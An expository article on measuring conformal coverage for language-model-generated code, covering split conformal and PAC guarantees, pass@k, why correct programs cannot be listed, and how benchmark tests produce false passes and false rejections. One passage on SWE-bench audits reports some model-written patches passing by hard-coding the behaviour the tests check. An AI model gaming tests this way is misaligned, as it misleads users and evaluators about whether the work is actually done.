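# Measuring Conformal Coverage for Generated Code When the Correct Programs Cannot Be Listed

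## What coverage means in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that turns a model's single guess into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on the set's coverage. Coverage is how often the set contains the right answer. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the technique in the 1990s. Most of its standard applications have answers that are easy to write down and compare, such as the label of a photograph or tomorrow's temperature.

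Conformal prediction fits programs written by language models less well. A programming task has infinitely many correct programs, meaning programs that meet its specification on every allowed input, and no general procedure can recognise them. Studies can therefore seldom report *correctness coverage*, the share of tasks whose set contains at least one correct program. They usually report *test-pass coverage* instead, the share of tasks whose set contains at least one program that passes the tests used. Both measures are adapted from the ordinary theory, which assumes that the right answer to every example used for tuning is known.

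A code-generating model is a language model that reads a description of what a program should do and writes the program piece by piece. It chooses the pieces partly at random, so two runs on the same description can produce different programs. A task is the description together with anything supplied with it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written tasks. Each consists of the opening line of a Python function, a short explanation, a reference solution (one correct program) and, on average, 7.7 unit tests. A unit test runs the program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. One task asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and gives 12 as the answer for [5, 8, 7, 1]. Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are the odd numbers at even positions.

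### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, requires a trained model and a separate set of examples with known answers, called the calibration set. The procedure appears in much the same form in Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, and in the textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

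1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the answer y looks wrong for the input x. With a classifier, a common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the miss rate the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
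4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

For example, a classifier might guess the programming language of a code snippet from four candidates, with nine calibration snippets and α = 0.2. If the scores of the right languages, in order, are 0.05, 0.11, 0.18, 0.24, 0.30, 0.37, 0.46, 0.62 and 0.91, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.62, because ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8. If the model gives a new snippet probabilities of 0.50 for Python, 0.40 for Ruby, 0.07 for Perl and 0.03 for JavaScript, the scores are 0.50, 0.60, 0.93 and 0.97. The prediction set is Python and Ruby, since only their scores are within the threshold.

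Eight of the nine calibration snippets, or 89%, have scores at or below 0.62, although the target is 80%. The excess comes from the n + 1 in the formula, where the added 1 accounts for the new snippet, which was not used to set the threshold.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new one is the same in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. So do random draws without replacement from a fixed set, as when someone shuffles a benchmark and splits it into calibration and test tasks. If no two scores tie, the new snippet's score for its true language, which is still unknown, is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks among itself and the nine calibration scores. It is at or below the eighth smallest calibration score exactly when it ranks among the lowest eight of the ten, which has probability 8/10.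 In general, the probability without ties is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and at most 1/(n + 1) more, and ties can only increase coverage.

This argument holds even if the model is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, each set is a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach the target but uninformative. However, the score must be chosen without looking at the calibration answers. The guarantee is lost if someone compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the better one and then calibrates it on the same examples. The calibration set must also be large enough for the sets to exclude any answers, which takes at least 19 examples for a 95% target. With nine scores and α = 0.05, the threshold would be the tenth smallest score, which does not exist, so by convention it is set to infinity and every possible answer is returned.

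Step 4 is easy with four languages, but in principle it requires scoring every possible answer, which is much harder in other problems. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes the step as a permutation test repeated for each trial answer. The user attaches the trial answer to the new input, tests whether the n + 1 examples still look exchangeable, and keeps the answer unless the test rejects. The p-value is the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the trial answer's score. For Ruby that is three in ten (0.60 itself, 0.62 and 0.91), which exceeds α, so Ruby stays in the set. For Perl it is one in ten, so Perl is excluded. Full conformal prediction, the more general procedure, also retrains the model for every trial answer. With numerical answers, a little algebra can often replace the search, since all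 values within a fixed distance of the prediction form an interval. Possible programs form neither a short list nor an interval, so a method for code has to replace this step with something else.

### Marginal and PAC guarantees

The 80% in the example is a marginal guarantee, which means it is an average over both the new snippet and the nine calibration snippets. Someone who calibrates once and then uses the threshold for a year gets the coverage that their own nine snippets happen to produce, and with so few snippets this can be far from 80%. A marginal guarantee does not even rule out an unlucky calibration batch that leads to misses on nearly all later inputs.

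A PAC guarantee (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory) deals with the unlucky batch explicitly. It takes two numbers. In the definition that Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, use, the miss rate on new inputs must be at most ε, and the probability of drawing a calibration set for which this fails must be below δ. Their rule for the threshold works by counting misses, that is, calibration examples whose right answer scores above the threshold. Find the largest k for which

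Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ < δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n, and take the smallest threshold with no more than k misses. The sum is the probability that a procedure whose true miss rate is exactly ε would show k misses or fewer on n examples. If it is small, a calibration result that good is hard to get by luck.

With 100 calibration examples, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the sum is 0.080 for k = 14 and 0.129 for k = 15. The rule allows 14 misses, so the threshold is the 86th smallest score. The marginal rule at α = 0.2 would use the 81st and allow 19 misses. With nine examples, no threshold qualifies, because a threshold with a true miss rate of 0.2 has no calibration misses with probability 0.8⁹, or about 0.134, which is above δ.

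So a PAC guarantee requires larger sets. It also requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. If the examples are only exchangeable, the calibration scores need not settle near their long-run distribution, however many there are.

Both guarantees still average over new inputs. If one task in five is hard, a method can reach 90% by covering all the easy tasks and half of the hard ones. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues contains a proof that no useful procedure can guarantee 90% on each single input when inputs vary continuously and nothing is known about the distribution. Any procedure that achieved this for every distribution would have to include every possible answer with probability at least 1 − α. When inputs fall into a few groups, a separate threshold for each group, computed from that group's calibration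 examples, guarantees coverage within each group.

### Learn Then Test

The rules above rely on the fact that raising the threshold only adds answers, so the miss rate cannot rise. Many procedures lack this simple structure, either because they have several settings to tune together or because the user cares about a quantity that can rise or fall as a setting changes, such as the share of wrong answers in the set. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to calibrate these procedures too.

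The risk is the quantity to be controlled, usually an average loss such as the miss rate. The user lists candidate settings in advance and, for each one, tests the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. The user computes each p-value from the calibration data, and it is small when the observed loss is so low that it would be unlikely if the risk exceeded α. Because there are many hypotheses, the user applies a correction that keeps the probability of even one false rejection below δ. The user may then choose any setting whose null hypothesis was rejected, even by reusing the same calibration data to see which gives the smallest sets. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the settings whose null hypotheses were rejected have risk at most α, which is a PAC-type guarantee. The guarantee requires independent calibration examples but does not require a monotone relation between setting and risk.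 Sometimes the test rejects no hypothesis, and the procedure then returns no setting.

The choice of correction affects how many misses a setting is allowed. With 100 examples, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1 as before, and the miss rate as the risk, the earlier binomial sum can serve as the p-value. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of hypotheses. With ten candidate settings, each then needs a p-value of at most 0.01, which allows 10 misses instead of 14. In fixed sequence testing, the user orders the settings from most to least promising without looking at the calibration data, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first one that fails. This keeps the limit at 14 misses, but a bad ordering can end the search before it reaches a good setting.

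### Code coverage and pass@k

In software testing, coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of its branches (the alternative paths at each "if"), that a set of tests executes. It describes a set of tests and one particular program, and involves no probability. A program can have full coverage and still be wrong. For example, a one-line function that should return the largest number in a list might return the last one instead. A test on [1, 2, 3] executes the whole function, and the function passes because the last number is also the largest.

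Researchers who study code generation use "coverage" in yet another sense. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) defines it as the fraction of problems that at least one of a model's samples solves, and *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich et al., 2025) uses it in the same sense. On programming tasks, this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests, averaged over tasks. In the terms used earlier, pass@k is the test-pass coverage of a set of k raw samples.

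Drawing exactly k programs per task and counting successes gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw more than they need, 200 per task for values of k up to 100. If c of m programs pass, their estimate for the task is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k).

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes five programs, two of them pass, and k = 2. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Using the pass rate of 2/5 to compute 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 gives a result that is too low on average, because it amounts to drawing with replacement, which can count the same failing program twice.

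The result depends heavily on k. When Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, the share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The metric does not depend on what else is in the set. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) use it as their main measure in *Beyond Pass@k*, but note that it does not distinguish a batch of near-duplicates from one of different attempts.

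The 56% was measured on one benchmark, with a number of attempts that the experimenters picked. They set no target in advance and had no calibration step to reach one. In conformal prediction, the user chooses the target, and the calibration data determine how large the sets must be to meet it on new inputs. Drawing a conclusion about new tasks from a pass count takes an extra argument. Suppose someone fixes k beforehand, draws k programs for each of 100 independently chosen tasks, and finds a passing program on 86 of them. By the binomial calculation above, this supports, with 90% confidence, a rate of at least 80% on new tasks from the same source, but not a rate of at least 86%.

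Calibration also cannot help when none of the sampled programs is correct. Brown and colleagues tried eight models of the Pythia family on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts each. The classifier in the earlier example can always reach its target by returning all four languages, but a set containing every sampled program may still contain no correct one.

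## Deciding what a set of programs must contain

Anyone who measures coverage for generated code must first define what a successful set contains. This was easy for the classifier that guessed programming languages, because each snippet has one right language, but a programming task has many correct programs, and a benchmark usually supplies just one of them.

Take the task of writing a Python function that removes the duplicates from a list of integers. The benchmark's author might supply this reference solution:

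```python
def dedupe(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

Renaming `out` to `result` gives another correct program, and so does adding a line that has no effect. Such changes can be made without limit, so there are infinitely many correct programs that use the same method. Another programmer might write `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, which does the same job with a dictionary, or `sorted(set(xs))`, which returns the values in increasing order. On [3, 1, 3, 2], the reference returns [3, 1, 2] and the sorting version returns [1, 2, 3]. Both are correct if the specification requires only that each value appear exactly once, in any order.

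### Why nobody can list the correct programs

A prediction set can contain infinitely many answers, as an interval of temperatures does. With programs, it is hard to recognise which answers are correct.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Two such properties are "removes the duplicates from every list" and "behaves like the reference on every input".

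A short argument shows why this holds for the duplicates task. For any program P that needs no input, we can write a function that runs P until it stops, ignores the result, and then removes duplicates correctly. This function is correct exactly when P stops. An algorithm that could judge every attempt at the task could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

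A variation of this argument shows that no machine can print every correct solution, one after another, without ever printing a wrong one. The function now runs P for only as many steps as the input list has elements. It returns an empty list if P stops within that time and otherwise removes duplicates properly, so it is correct on every list exactly when P never stops. If such a machine existed, one could run P while watching the printout, and eventually either P would stop or the function would appear. That would again solve Turing's problem, so the machine cannot exist. A machine can still print all programs in order of length, which includes the wrong ones, or endless renamed copies of the reference, which leaves out other correct programs.

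People can still prove that a particular program is correct, and the proof is easy for the reference above. Exhaustive testing also works when there are few inputs. For example, there are 156 lists of at most three elements drawn from five integers, and testing a program on all of them shows whether it is correct on those lists. A program that passes may still fail on longer lists, as the function in the last argument does if P stops after four steps.

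### Candidate coverage events

Suppose a model returns three programs for the duplicates task: the dictionary version, the sorting version, and a faulty one that compares each element only with its neighbour and so leaves [3, 1, 3, 2] unchanged. Whether this set succeeds depends on how the study defines success.

| The set must contain | Does the example set succeed? | Can a study measure it? |
|---|---|---|
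| The reference solution | No | Yes, by comparing text |
| At least one correct program | Yes, it has two | Only with a proof, or with a stand-in such as tests |
| A given share of the correct programs | Unclear until someone assigns weights | Only against a finite list or a sample |
| Every correct program | No | Yes, but every finite list fails |
| One program from each behavioural class | No | Only on chosen inputs |

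If the reference is correct, any set that contains it also contains a correct program. Coverage of the reference therefore can't exceed correctness coverage, but it may be much lower, because an exact comparison counts both correct programs in the example as misses.

The share of correct programs that a set contains is hard to define, because there are infinitely many correct programs and they cannot all have the same positive weight. We could weight each program by how likely the model is to write it, but then the share would depend on the model, and adding rewordings that no user needs would raise a set's share. We could instead use a fixed list of known correct programs, but then the share would depend on which programs have been found. A set that contains two of five known programs has a share of 40%, which drops to 33% if someone finds a sixth that is not in the set.

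Two programs belong to the same behavioural class if they return the same output on every input. When the specification allows only one output per input, all correct programs form a single class, so requiring one program from each class means requiring at least one correct program. When the specification allows any output order, there are infinitely many classes, because a program may choose a different order for every list. A study can make the number finite by comparing programs only on a fixed, finite set of inputs. The list [3, 1, 3, 2] has six permitted outputs, and running the programs in the example set produces two of them. Adding the list [5, 5, 4], which has two permitted outputs, raises the number of classes from six to twelve.

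Most recent work on generated output requires the set to contain at least one acceptable answer. This is sensible for code because someone who needs a working function needs only one. The requirement is also well defined, even though nobody can list all the correct programs. The main difficulty is verifying that a program is correct, which is why evaluations rely on tests.

### From the label to any acceptable answer

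The relaxation was first developed for tasks other than code generation. *Relaxed Conformal Prediction Cascades for Efficient Inference Over Many Labels* (2020) dealt with tasks with very many candidate answers, where ordinary conformal sets can be too large to use and slow to compute. Each calibration example comes with a set of admissible answers, and a prediction set succeeds if it contains any one of them. The 2021 version of the paper has "expanded admission" in its title.

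Expanded admission changes only which score calibration records for each task. Suppose the scoring function gives the reference for the duplicates task a score of 0.9, the dictionary version 0.3 and the sorting version 0.5, where high scores mean that an answer looks wrong. Ordinary split conformal prediction would record 0.9 for this task. Expanded admission records the lowest score among the admissible answers, 0.3. Lower recorded scores give a lower threshold and therefore smaller sets. The ranking argument for ordinary coverage still holds for the lowest admissible score of each task. On a new task, that score is within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, in which case the set contains the answer with that score.

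The people who prepare the calibration data don't need to know every correct answer. If they miss some, the lowest score they record may be too high but never too low. The sets may then be larger than necessary, but they still contain a correct answer at the promised rate. Accepting a wrong answer as correct is more dangerous, because it can make the threshold too low.

In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) replace the list of answers with an admission function A, which they assume can take any output y and return 1 if it is good enough. Their target is a PAC guarantee that the set contains at least one y with A(y) = 1. This suits free text, because A only has to be evaluated on outputs that the model actually writes. In practice, though, all their admission functions accept an output only if it is close enough to a reference. A trivia answer had to match an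 annotated answer exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation. A news summary had to reach a set level of word overlap with human summaries. For a chest X-ray report, an automatic labeller had to assign the same 14 labels to the generated report as to a radiologist's.

Code can avoid this dependence because a program can be run. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same event, with an admission function that accepts a program if it passes all the test cases. Its example is a task that several sorting algorithms solve equally well. Any of them passes a test of its output, regardless of which one the benchmark's author wrote.

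Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, go back to a list of answers but make it longer. They criticise an earlier method for code because it was designed for a single correct program per task. During calibration they draw extra programs from the model, run the tests, and add those that pass to the known correct programs for the task. A set succeeds if it shares at least one program with this enlarged list, and the loss for the task is 1 if it shares none:

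loss = 1{T(X) ∩ Ỹ = ∅},

where T(X) is the prediction set for task X and Ỹ is the enlarged list.

This event is narrower than the set containing a correct program. Suppose a set's only correct program is the dictionary version. If that version never appeared among the extra samples, the set counts as a miss. Measured coverage therefore depends on how many extra programs the experimenters drew. Ignoring faulty programs that pass the tests, it tends to be too low.

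### When it is unclear which answer is right

A task can also have several candidate answers because people disagree about which one is right. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in the classification of skin conditions, where doctors rank the conditions they consider plausible for each image. The usual practice is to reduce these rankings to one winning label and calibrate on that. The conformal guarantee then holds for winning labels, which may not be what anyone cares about.

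Stutz and colleagues preserve the disagreement among doctors by giving each diagnosis a weight. A doctor who ranks eczema first and psoriasis second adds 1 to eczema and 1/2 to psoriasis, and they then scale the totals over all doctors to sum to one. With only this doctor, the weights would be 2/3 and 1/3. A set containing only eczema would include the highest-weighted diagnosis but cover only two thirds of the total weight. In their case study, ordinary calibration on the highest-weighted diagnoses with a target of 72% fell short by 10% on average when measured against the doctors' annotations.

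Their remedy is to draw several labels at random for each calibration image, in proportion to the weights, and to use them all. This lowers the guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, which is 80% when α = 0.1, because the method computes a p-value from each round of drawn labels and averages them, and an average of dependent p-values can be too small by a factor of up to two. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores the 1 − α guarantee with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the tested hypothesis is true. An average of e-values has the same property, even if they depend on one another, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

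The doctors' problem is more like requiring a set to contain a share of the answers than requiring it to contain at least one. A patient has a particular condition, and a set that names some other plausible condition may not help. Under expanded admission, the eczema-only set would get full credit if eczema was on the admissible list.

Both situations occur in programming. If the user does not mind about order, either version of the duplicates function will do, and it is right to require only that the set contain at least one correct program. But people also say "remove the duplicates" when they have a particular order in mind. Suppose seven in ten users want the original order and three want the values sorted. A set with only the dictionary version satisfies 70% of them, and adding the sorting version satisfies the rest. Tests written for one reading of the request cannot detect this difference.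 Shahrokhi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both use the tests to define what the user meant, which seems reasonable for benchmark tasks with careful descriptions but less so for a hasty one-line request.

### One name for several events

It is often unclear which event a published coverage rate measures. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies that apply conformal methods to language models, only four of which list code generation as a task. They define the empirical coverage rate as the fraction of test examples whose prediction set contains "the true output". This definition works for multiple-choice questions, but they acknowledge that open-ended tasks may have no unique correct response. They also warn that the guarantee in *Conformal Language Modeling* is only as meaningful as its admission function.

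The methods for open-ended questions also differ in what they treat as the true output. ConU calibrates on the sampled answer judged to mean the same as the reference, while COPU adds the reference to the candidates whenever the model has failed to produce it. If an evaluation also adds the reference on its test questions, a set can get credit for an answer the model never wrote. This is impossible in real use, where the answer is unknown. Two studies that both report 90% coverage may therefore have measured different things.

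### Why set size has to accompany coverage

The set of all programs is useless, yet it has 100% coverage under every event in the table because it contains the reference, every correct program and a member of every behavioural class.

Some methods do return the whole output space. Shahrokhi and colleagues do this on some tasks to preserve the guarantee, because sampling may turn up no correct program. They call it abstention. If a method abstains on 30 of 100 tasks and returns a short list containing a passing program on 60 of the other 70, its test-pass coverage is 90%, but a user gets a passing program to look at on only 60 tasks.

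If even one set contains all programs, the average set size is infinite, so a study has to average over the remaining tasks and state the abstention rate separately. Readers also need the coverage on the tasks without abstention, which in the example is 60 out of 70, or about 86%.

Quach and colleagues report the final size of the set and the share of samples that the method draws after it already has an acceptable answer. A small set can still involve a lot of wasted sampling, since a method may draw twenty outputs and keep only three. Size can also overstate how much a set offers the user. Three copies of the same function with different variable names count as three programs, although a user who has read one learns nothing from the other two.

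### Languages small enough to list

Some program spaces are small enough to search completely. Researchers who build programs from examples often use a domain-specific language, which offers only a few operations for one kind of job. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants to count the transactions above five dollars in a handwritten ledger. Four candidate programs count, respectively, the digits above 5, the digits 7 and 8, the digits below 4, and the digits from 3 to 7.

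In this work the conformal sets contain digits. An image classifier reads four handwritten amounts, and conformal prediction turns its guesses into the sets {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The user says that the right count is 2. All four candidate programs can return 2 under some reading of the digits, so the tool, SmartLabel, keeps them all. It then asks the user what the second digit is. The answer is 0, so the program that counts 7s and 8s can only return 1, and SmartLabel removes it. It keeps asking questions until all the remaining programs give the same outputs. On 112 tasks it found the intended program 98% of the time, with an average of 4.9 rounds of questions, compared with at most 65% for earlier techniques.

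All four candidates count the digits from some a to some b, and there are only 55 such programs with 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 9. Running them on the ten lists that hold a single digit tells any two apart, so equivalence is easy to decide here. Ordinary split conformal prediction would also work on this language, because a model could score all 55 programs and return those within the threshold. Exactly one program is correct for the ledger task, so all the events in the table are equivalent. The events differ only when the language can express one behaviour in several ways, and Rice's theorem applies once the language allows arbitrary loops.

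### When a set is worth returning

If the user has the tests, a set of programs is of little use. The user can draw programs one at a time, run the tests on each, and keep the first that passes. This search finds a passing program whenever the batch contains one, so returning only that program gives the same test-pass coverage as returning the whole batch, and the user doesn't have to read the rest.

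A set makes more sense when tests exist for the calibration tasks but not for the new one. Xu and colleagues assume this and run tests only during calibration. The guarantee is then about tests that nobody has written for the new task, and it relies on that task being exchangeable with benchmark tasks that came with tests. There are also cases in between, such as a user with two quick examples who can discard every program that fails them. Coverage is then measured on the remaining programs with a stricter check.

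Without tests, someone has to choose from the set, and the benefit depends on how well that person can tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Suppose each set has five programs, and 90% of the sets contain exactly one correct program while the rest contain none. Someone who always recognizes the correct program will get one on 90% of tasks, compared with 18% for someone who picks at random.

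## Choosing a check that stands in for correctness

Measuring coverage requires deciding whether each program in a set is correct. No general procedure can do this, so researchers use a check to accept or reject each program instead of proving it correct. Checks sometimes accept incorrect programs (false passes) or reject correct ones (false rejections). False passes can raise test-pass coverage above correctness coverage, and false rejections can lower it below.

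| Check | What it needs | Typical false pass | Typical false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied tests | Tests that come with the task | A program that fails only on untested inputs | A program that breaks a rule found only in the tests |
| Generated inputs and a reference | A reference solution and a way to generate inputs | A program that fails only on inputs the generator seldom produces | A program whose output differs from the reference's but is also allowed |
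| Model-written tests | A model and the task description | A program with the same misreading as the tests | A program that contradicts a wrong expected output |
| Agreement among samples | Several programs and some inputs | A mistake that most samples share | A correct program that few samples agree with |
| A model as judge | A model and instructions for judging | Plausible code with a subtle fault | Correct code that looks unusual |
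| Formal proof | A formal specification and a proof | A program that meets a wrong specification | A correct program that nobody manages to prove correct |

### Tests supplied with the task

Supplied tests are the usual choice because they are already available and run in seconds, but they can miss a large fault. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) discusses a HumanEval task that asks for the average of the integers from n to m, rounded and written in binary, or −1 if n is greater than m. A program without the −1 rule passes tests on the pairs (1, 5) and (7, 13). These tests execute every line of the program, so code coverage is 100% even though the rule is missing. A test on (7, 5) exposes the fault. In the paper's experiments, tests that a model wrote to increase code coverage revealed only 18% of the faults on HumanEval and 24% on LiveCodeBench, a collection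 of contest problems.

The harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results, can also be faulty. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which a system was repairing the PHP interpreter. The repaired interpreter also ran part of the harness, so the program under test was also used to evaluate the results.

### What n passed tests show

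Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs in some distribution, and we test it on n independent random draws from that distribution. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is below 5% whenever

p > 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the program passes all n tests, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on that distribution is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 63% for 3 tests, 26% for 10, 2.0% for 150 and 0.5% for 600. For large n it is close to 3/n.

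A program that rarely fails can still be incorrect, because a correct program must meet its specification on every allowed input. For example, a function that identifies leap years by checking only whether 4 divides the year is wrong for three years in every 400, including 1900 and 2100. With this failure rate of 0.75%, it passes all of 150 random tests about 32% of the time, but someone who works with dates from 1900 will run into the fault. One relaxed definition of correctness, called α-code entailment, tolerates failures on a small share of inputs.

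The formula does not apply to hand-written tests, because people don't choose the inputs at random. Choosing inputs deliberately can make the tests much stronger than random ones. Anyone who knows the rule for leap years will test 1900, and that test catches a fault that 150 random tests often miss. But a test writer can also overlook a whole class of inputs, such as the pairs with n greater than m in the averaging task. If we drew both numbers at random from 1 to 100, nearly half of the pairs would expose the missing rule, and ten pairs would all miss it only about once in 1,000 attempts. A HumanEval task has about eight hand-written tests on average. Even if those were random draws, passing all eight would only rule out failure rates above 31%.

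The limit also assumes a single program that existed before anyone drew the tests. When a method samples many programs, some incorrect ones may pass by luck. If a model writes 100 programs that each fail on half of all inputs, an average of 12 or 13 will pass three random tests. To get a limit that holds for all k programs at once, we can use the Bonferroni correction again and replace 0.05 with 0.05/k. With 150 tests, the limit on the failure rate rises from 2.0% for one program to 4.9% for 100 programs.

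### Generated inputs and a reference solution

When a task has a reference solution, a computer can produce as many tests as there is time to run. For each test, it generates an input, runs the reference and the new program on it, and compares the outputs. Fuzzing, a common way to generate the inputs, starts from a few examples and changes them at random.

EvalPlus, which Jiawei Liu and colleagues published in 2023, applied this idea to HumanEval. A language model wrote the starting inputs, and a program then altered them while preserving their types, for example by shuffling a list or changing a number. This produced about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval originally had. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) report in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* that the added tests lowered pass@k scores by up to 28.9%. A large share of the programs counted as correct on HumanEval had therefore passed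 only because there were so few tests.

However, the limit from the last section now applies to the fuzzer's distribution, which may be quite unlike the inputs that users supply. The limit also requires independent draws, which a fuzzer does not produce if it keeps altering its own earlier inputs.

The comparison can also reject correct programs. The duplicates task allows any order, but an exact comparison of outputs rejects the sorting version. A better check tests the property that the specification requires, in this case that each value appears exactly once, although someone has to write that property for each task. The fuzzer must also stay within the allowed inputs, because two correct programs may behave differently on an input that the specification excludes.

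### How often passing programs are wrong

Recent audits have mostly examined larger tasks, many of them from SWE-bench. In each SWE-bench task, the model is given an issue (a bug report or feature request) from an open-source Python project and writes a patch, a change to the existing code. The benchmark then checks the patch with the developers' own tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after software engineers reviewed the tests and descriptions.

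*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the standard evaluation runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix, so a patch can break something else in the project and still pass. According to Wu and colleagues, 68 of the 877 passing patches in that study (7.8%) failed a broader set of tests. The study also generated inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix might differ, and 260 patches behaved differently. People then inspected 77 patches and judged 22 to be incorrect. The other 55 were acceptable or too unclear to settle, so a difference from the developers' fix is a reason to look more closely at a patch but doesn't prove it incorrect.

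*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote tests for code near the developers' fix that the existing tests did not execute. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to catch them. The final tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

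In one of their examples, the task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out this conversion and still passed, because the original tests used only passwords that were already text. Calling these patches incorrect assumes that a password may also be a number, so even a count of false passes depends on how someone reads the specification.

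*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a clearer case, also from Django. One issue required changes to a function that makes text safe to display and to later code that handles web addresses. The tests check the function's output but never run the later code, so a patch that fixes only the function passes.

Models sometimes pass the tests without solving the task. *EviACT* (2026) reports how often this happened with one repair system, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two people independently read 100 passing patches, 25 from each of four benchmarks, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They judged 78 correct and could not decide about 10. The other 12 passed without a general repair, for instance by hard-coding the behaviour the tests checked. Between 12% and 22% of these passing patches were therefore incorrect, which is consistent with the 19.8% that Yu and colleagues found with a very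 different method.

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, are stricter. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches. The reasons for rejection included poor code quality as well as real faults, so this figure is not a false-pass rate. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

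All these figures are shares of passing patches. To correct a coverage figure, a study may also need the share of incorrect programs that pass, which can be very different. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, and all 700 correct ones pass the tests, along with 100 of the 300 incorrect ones. Then 12.5% of the 800 passing programs are incorrect, but 33% of the incorrect programs pass.

### How often tests refuse correct programs

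A project's developers write tests to confirm that their own fix works. They have no reason to allow for other solutions, so their tests can reject a correct patch from a model that never saw the fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of the developers' solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description did not mention.

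Pylint, a tool that examines Python code, has an example of a narrow test. An issue asked for a diagram feature to recognise type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but the issue description doesn't mention it. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails at the import, before any tests run.

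A benchmark task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has unstated requirements. The developers fixed three issues in one function at once and tested all three, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks the auditors examined. They chose tasks that a model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. The 82 flawed tasks they found are 16% of the full 500, but they did not examine the tasks outside their sample.

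In the METR study, maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks. They found valid patches for only one task, or 3.7%. This low rate does not necessarily contradict the OpenAI audit, because METR did not select tasks for difficulty, and a sample of 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

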